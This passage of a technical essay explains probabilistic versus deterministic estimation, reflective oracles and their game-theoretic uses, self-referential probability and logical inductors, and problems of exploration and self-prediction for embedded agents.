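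"Almost always" has to be very strict. With L = 1,000, M = 2,000 and c = 100, the probability of error must be below 2^(−3100). An error rate of one in a trillion, about 2^(−40), would still allow mistakes on inputs whose shortest description is longer than about 40 bits, which include nearly all 100-bit inputs. So the argument does not show that a program is always right if its error rate is only tiny by everyday standards.

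It does show that a reasoner who adopts this distribution still faces the question of P versus BPP. Steinhardt expects the answer to come from better pseudorandom numbers rather than from careful reasoning about which inputs are likely. The generators built from hard functions fit this expectation because they work without assumptions about the inputs.

### Estimating by sampling

Coins are also useful for estimating a fixed quantity, such as the proportion of a circuit's inputs for which it outputs 1. We run the circuit on N random inputs and count the 1s. This is like counting heads in N tosses of a biased coin, so the typical error is at most 1/(2√N), however many inputs the circuit has. That is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 samples and 0.05 for a million. With 40,000 samples, the estimate is off by more than one percentage point less than once in a thousand attempts.

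A deterministic program that can run the circuit but not examine it has no comparable method, because the inputs it hasn't tried could all give a different output. To guarantee an estimate within one percentage point, it would have to try at least 98% of the inputs, which is more than 10^30 runs for 100-bit inputs.

A program that can examine the circuit may do better. Under the 1997 assumption, it can run the circuit on a generator's output for every seed and average the results. If a deterministic polynomial-time method could estimate every circuit's proportion to within 10 percentage points, then P would equal BPP, because a probabilistic program with a fixed input can be written as a circuit whose inputs are the coin flips.

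In its programme on competing with sampling, the Alignment Research Center studies whether deterministic reasoning can estimate the average output of a neural network as accurately as sampling can in the same time. The estimator may use an explanation of how the particular network works.

A single artificial neuron shows how this could work. Suppose it has 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. It multiplies each by 0.1, adds them up, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The total approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average output should be about 1/√(2π), or 0.3989. The exact value is 0.3979, a difference of about 0.001. Sampling would take about 340,000 samples to get a typical error this small.

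Suppose instead that one input has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The average and standard deviation of the total are the same as before, but the total is always +1 or −1, so the average output is exactly 0.5. The bell-curve estimate is off by about 0.1, and 25 samples would typically be as accurate. A good estimator has to detect that only one input matters, or use an explanation that includes this fact.

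The Center has reported deterministic methods that compete with sampling on some random problems, including estimating the permanents of random tables and the average outputs of wide networks with random weights. In these networks, many small contributions add up, as in the first neuron. Training can make a network's weights more like the second neuron's.

Deterministic estimates could save the most computation when events are rare. If a circuit outputs 1 for one input in a billion, 10,000 random samples will almost certainly all give 0, and estimating the proportion to within about 10% takes around 10^11 samples. But if the output is 1 only when three separate groups of ten input bits are all 1s, multiplying the groups' probabilities gives the exact proportion, 2^(−30), without running the circuit.

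## Predicting oneself

Estimating a circuit's average output doesn't change it. But if a program consults a predictor about what the program will do and acts on the answer, the correct prediction can depend on the prediction made.

### The contrary program

Suppose a program C calls a predictor to find out whether C will output 1 or 0, and then outputs the other digit. Every definite answer is wrong, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. Giving the predictor a halting oracle doesn't help, because C calls the predictor and so is not an ordinary program.

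A predictor that can answer at random does better if C's question is about probabilities. Suppose the question is "Is the probability that C outputs 1 greater than 1/2?", and the predictor answers yes with probability q. C outputs 1 when the answer is no, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 1/2, C outputs 1 more than half the time. The predictor should then always answer yes, which would make q equal to 1.
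- If q is above 1/2, C outputs 1 less than half the time. The predictor should always answer no, which would make q equal to 0.
- If q is exactly 1/2, C outputs 1 exactly half the time. This is the borderline case, and if we accept either answer there, the predictor can toss a fair coin.

Only q = 1/2 is consistent. The predictor still can't predict what C will do on a particular run, but it gives C's probabilities correctly.

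### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed that one predictor, called a reflective oracle, can do this for all programs at once, including those that consult it. A query consists of a program M, which may flip coins and consult the oracle, and a fraction p. The oracle answers yes if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of yes. Each answer is independent of the others, even when a program repeats a query.

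The oracle's probabilities can be irrational. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself twice with p = 1/2, and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − q)², which must equal 1/2 by the same reasoning as for C. So q is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29.3%.

To prove that such an oracle exists, we start with a list of guesses. The list gives every program, at every stage of its run, a probability of eventually outputting 1, and gives every query a probability of the answer yes. We then revise the list by looking one step ahead:

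- If the program's next step is an ordinary one, its new probability is the old probability of the stage that follows.
- If the next step is a coin flip or a query, its new probability is the average over the possible next stages, weighted by how likely the list makes them.
- If the program has halted, its probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output.
- The new probability of a yes to the query about M and p is 1 if the list puts M above p, 0 if it puts M below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it puts M exactly at p.

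A list that is one of its own possible revisions describes a reflective oracle. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many numbers, guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem applies only if the possible revisions change without gaps, which is why the oracle must be free to randomise at the threshold. If it always had to give the same answer there, the probability of a yes would jump from 0 to 1, skipping the value of 1/2 that C requires.

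There can be more than one solution. If a program outputs 1 when the oracle answers yes and 0 when it answers no, then q = 0, q = 1/2 and q = 1 are all consistent. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different answers about the same program, and each answer is correct for the program run with that oracle.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle then behaves as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5.

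### Players who predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that try to run each other's code before choosing, neither ever finishes. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In this game's equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2.

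Fallenstein and colleagues obtain the equilibrium from the oracle. Each player has two actions, with utilities between 0 and 1. A helper program simulates the outcome of each action and outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

On average this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player queries the oracle about the helper program with p = 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes, action 0 if no. The helper's simulation includes the other player, who also consults the oracle, but nobody has to run anyone else's code to the end, because the oracle answers in one step.

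In matching pennies, let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and let s and t be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's helper outputs 1 with probability t, and the second player's with probability 1 − s. If t were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and t would be 0. If t were below 1/2, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and t would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so t is 1/2, and similarly s is 1/2.

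Each player takes an action that is at least as good as the alternative, without ever deciding to toss a coin. Their choices are random only because the oracle randomises between equally good actions. The argument that an agent can't gain by choosing at random therefore still holds for each player separately. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every reflective oracle produces a Nash equilibrium in this way, and that every equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle.

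### How strong a reflective oracle is

No program can act as a reflective oracle, even if it can flip coins. A reflective oracle lets us fill in the table of program outputs that is equivalent to a completion of PA. For each entry, we query the oracle about the program with p = 1/2 and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. The answer has to match any output the program gives, so the whole table is correct. A program that flips coins has probability zero of producing such a table. The oracle's power therefore doesn't come from randomness, even though it answers some queries at random.

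Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit. At stage k, their algorithm considers ways to assign rounded probabilities to the first k queries. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and rejects any assignment that conflicts with the results. There are finitely many assignments at each stage, and because a reflective oracle exists, at least one chain of them is never rejected. The algorithm follows one chain until it fails, then backs up and tries another, and its answers eventually converge.

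They also proved that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles may still make it possible, because their answers about programs that obviously loop forever are unconstrained and could encode the halting oracle. A comment on *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* points out that other reflective oracles are "low", which means that the halting problem for machines with the oracle is no harder than the ordinary one. A low oracle cannot solve the ordinary halting problem, because machines with the oracle could then solve their own halting problem, which is impossible.

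A weaker version is computable. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes oracles that answer questions only about programs with short enough running times. These programs may also consult the oracle.

### Learners among their own hypotheses

Someone who plays a game repeatedly can learn the other player's strategy by starting with a list of possible strategies and updating the probability of each one. This works if the true strategy is on the list. If the other player is learning in the same way, the list has to include the best responses of players who use that same list. Economists call this the grain of truth problem, and for a long time they could solve it only for small lists.

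For example, Leike and colleagues consider a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until the other player defects, then always defects. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also one of them. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set. More generally, a player who predicts every strategy in a set tends to need more computing power than any of those strategies.

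The strategies that programs can compute with a fixed reflective oracle form a list without this problem. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses to mixtures of the whole list. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues used this to prove that players who know the rules of a repeated game, and learn only about each other, end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2025).

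Reflective oracles also improve on Solomonoff induction. In some sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this repetition, although a rescaled version learns it. The three choose the odd bits using the predictor's own forecasts, so that it keeps giving the repeated bits too low a probability.

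Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle always learns such rules. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that is certain of the repeated (even) bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits. This hypothesis is on the predictor's list, because programs with the oracle can calculate the forecasts. If it takes 20 bits to describe, including fixed overheads, the predictor gives any string at least 2^(−20) times the probability that the hypothesis does. The two agree on the odd bits, so the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits must multiply to at least 2^(−20). The predictor can therefore give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence is.

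Kusum also constructs an equally good predictor whose forecasts store every hypothesis on its list. After each of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, the predictor's forecast encodes one probability from one hypothesis. A probability p is stored as 1/3 + p/3, so 0.6 becomes about 0.533. Any sequence begins with at most one of these strings, so the storage spoils at most one forecast.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

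A reasoner's beliefs can refer to themselves even when no program consults an oracle. Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic can define truth, because such a formula could be used to write a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a theory could describe its own probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

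They add a symbol for the theory's probabilities to its language and require that whenever the probability of a sentence is strictly between a and b, the theory gives probability 1 to the statement that it is. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with a sentence G, which states that its own probability is less than 0.3.

If the probability of G were below 0.3, the theory would be certain of that fact. But that fact is G, so G would have probability 1. If the probability were above 0.3, the theory would be certain that G is false, so G would have probability 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.3.

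The theory cannot assign probability 1 to this exact value, because it would then also assign probability 1 to G being false. It does assign probability 1 to the value being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for any narrower range around 0.3. Within these ranges, it assigns probability 0.3 to the value being slightly below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more. This is why the rule only covers ranges without their endpoints.

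Kakutani's theorem again proves that suitable probabilities exist. They are coherent, so no program can calculate them, but *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* shows how to calculate some with a halting oracle. These probabilities obey the rule when they refer to themselves through the formula that defines them. The construction relies on a program that would make the probabilities behave in a particular way if the underlying theory ever proved that they don't. A consistent theory therefore can't prove such things, which leaves room for the fixed point but also means that the theory can prove very little of use about the probabilities. A commenter adds that, unless the rule is weakened, probabilities that obey it can't give a positive probability to their obeying it.

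Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. The resulting theory may leave the probability of a self-referential sentence undetermined between 0 and 1.

A logical inductor reaches a similar balance, and it avoids Tarski's problem because its prices are computable. For each day n, take the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share eventually gains 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 60 cents. No efficient trader can make such profits forever, so the prices approach 50 cents as n grows.

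But the prices cannot stay on one side of 50 cents. If every price from some day on were 50 cents or more, all the later sentences would be false, and a trader could sell shares in them without ever paying out. If every price were below 50 cents, a trader could profit by buying. The price must therefore keep crossing 50 cents by ever smaller amounts. The reflective oracle balances the contrary program by answering at random, but the logical inductor is deterministic and uses these fluctuations instead. Traders can't exploit them by buying just below 50 cents and selling just above, because their orders must change gradually with the price.

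### An agent that knows what it will do

An agent may try to choose between two actions by comparing its expected utility conditional on taking each one. To calculate this for action A, it divides by the probability that it takes A. If the agent is certain that it will take B, that probability is zero and the calculation is undefined.

Near-certainty can be just as harmful. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an agent that can take A, which pays $10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true, or B, which always pays $5. G states that its own probability is less than 0.1, so by the earlier argument its probability is exactly 0.1, and A should be worth about $9. But suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take B, and believes that if it took A, the probability of G would be 0.6. A then seems to be worth only $4, so the agent takes B, as it expected to.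 Its belief about A hardly affects the overall probability of G, because the agent considers taking A so unlikely. The commenter found nothing in the rules for coherent, self-describing probabilities that excludes this belief.

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by replacing the agent's actual choice in a model of the world with each action, and calculating what follows. This requires someone to specify which part of the model is the agent. Another solution is for the agent to take any action it is certain it won't take. Like the contrary program, such an agent makes certainty about its own choice impossible.

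The agent could also explore by occasionally acting at random. Suppose it faces a new choice of this kind each round, and A pays $10 in 90% of rounds. In 1% of rounds, the agent tosses a coin to choose between A and B. Over 10,000 rounds, it takes A about 50 times, even if it otherwise always takes B. It receives about $450 from those 50 rounds and learns that A is worth about $9. Once it prefers A, exploring costs it about 2 cents a round, because it takes B in one round out of 200 and loses an average of $4 each time.

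A deterministic agent can do the same with pseudorandom numbers. For example, it could explore in round n if the two digits of π starting at place 2^n are both 0. If the agent's own predictor can't find a pattern in these digits in time, it gives exploration a probability of about 1% each round. Every action then keeps a positive probability, so the agent can sensibly ask what would follow from each. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal of pseudorandomisation uses this idea. An opponent with more computing power could still anticipate the exploration and react differently in those rounds.

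### What rare actions teach

Results from rare random actions may not show what would happen if the agent took the same action regularly. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Both copies begin by cooperating, and each explores at its own random times. When one explores by defecting, the other is almost certainly cooperating, so the defector scores 3 instead of 2. Each copy learns that defecting scores higher, and both switch to it. They now score 1 a round, and exploring by cooperating usually scores 0, so neither switches back.

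If the copies explored using the same pseudorandom digits, they would always explore together. Defecting would then earn each copy 1 and cooperating would earn it 2, so both would learn to cooperate. What each copy learns therefore depends on whether their exploratory moves are linked, even if the rest of their code is identical.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that use reflective oracles to predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents, so it cooperates with an exact copy. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect, because they model a change in their own action as leaving the copy's action unchanged. Exploring at times independent of the copy's exploration pushes a learner towards defecting, whether or not its deliberate choices are linked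 to the copy's.

Exploration can also be dangerous, since some mistakes are permanent. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that chooses the best action according to its current beliefs may keep avoiding an action that seems risky and never find out that it is safe. They instead use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. They prove that such agents approach a Nash equilibrium even when they don't know the rules of the game at the start.

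An agent that predicts its own later actions may have reason to fear them. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, imagines an agent that wants to swim to another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −100. The agent should jump in only if it thinks its chance of sinking is below 1/101, or about 1%. If its initial estimate is higher, it never jumps and never learns that it would have swum. Regular exploration makes this worse. If the agent picks between swimming and sinking at random 4% of the time, it actually has a 2% chance of drowning.

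If the agent planned all its moves in advance, it could count on swimming, but it could no longer allow for outside interference with its later actions. Wyeth gives the example of a robot in a radioactive room, where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that assumes it will follow its plan would keep going back into the room.

Wyeth's own agent uses a reflective version of Solomonoff induction, which gives every finite history a positive probability. The agent can therefore always calculate what would follow from an action, even after reading its own source code. But the probability of an action it won't take can become extremely small, and Wyeth leaves open how the agent then behaves. Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent with almost complete trust in itself acts almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken because the agent may underestimate the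 value of actions it doesn't take.
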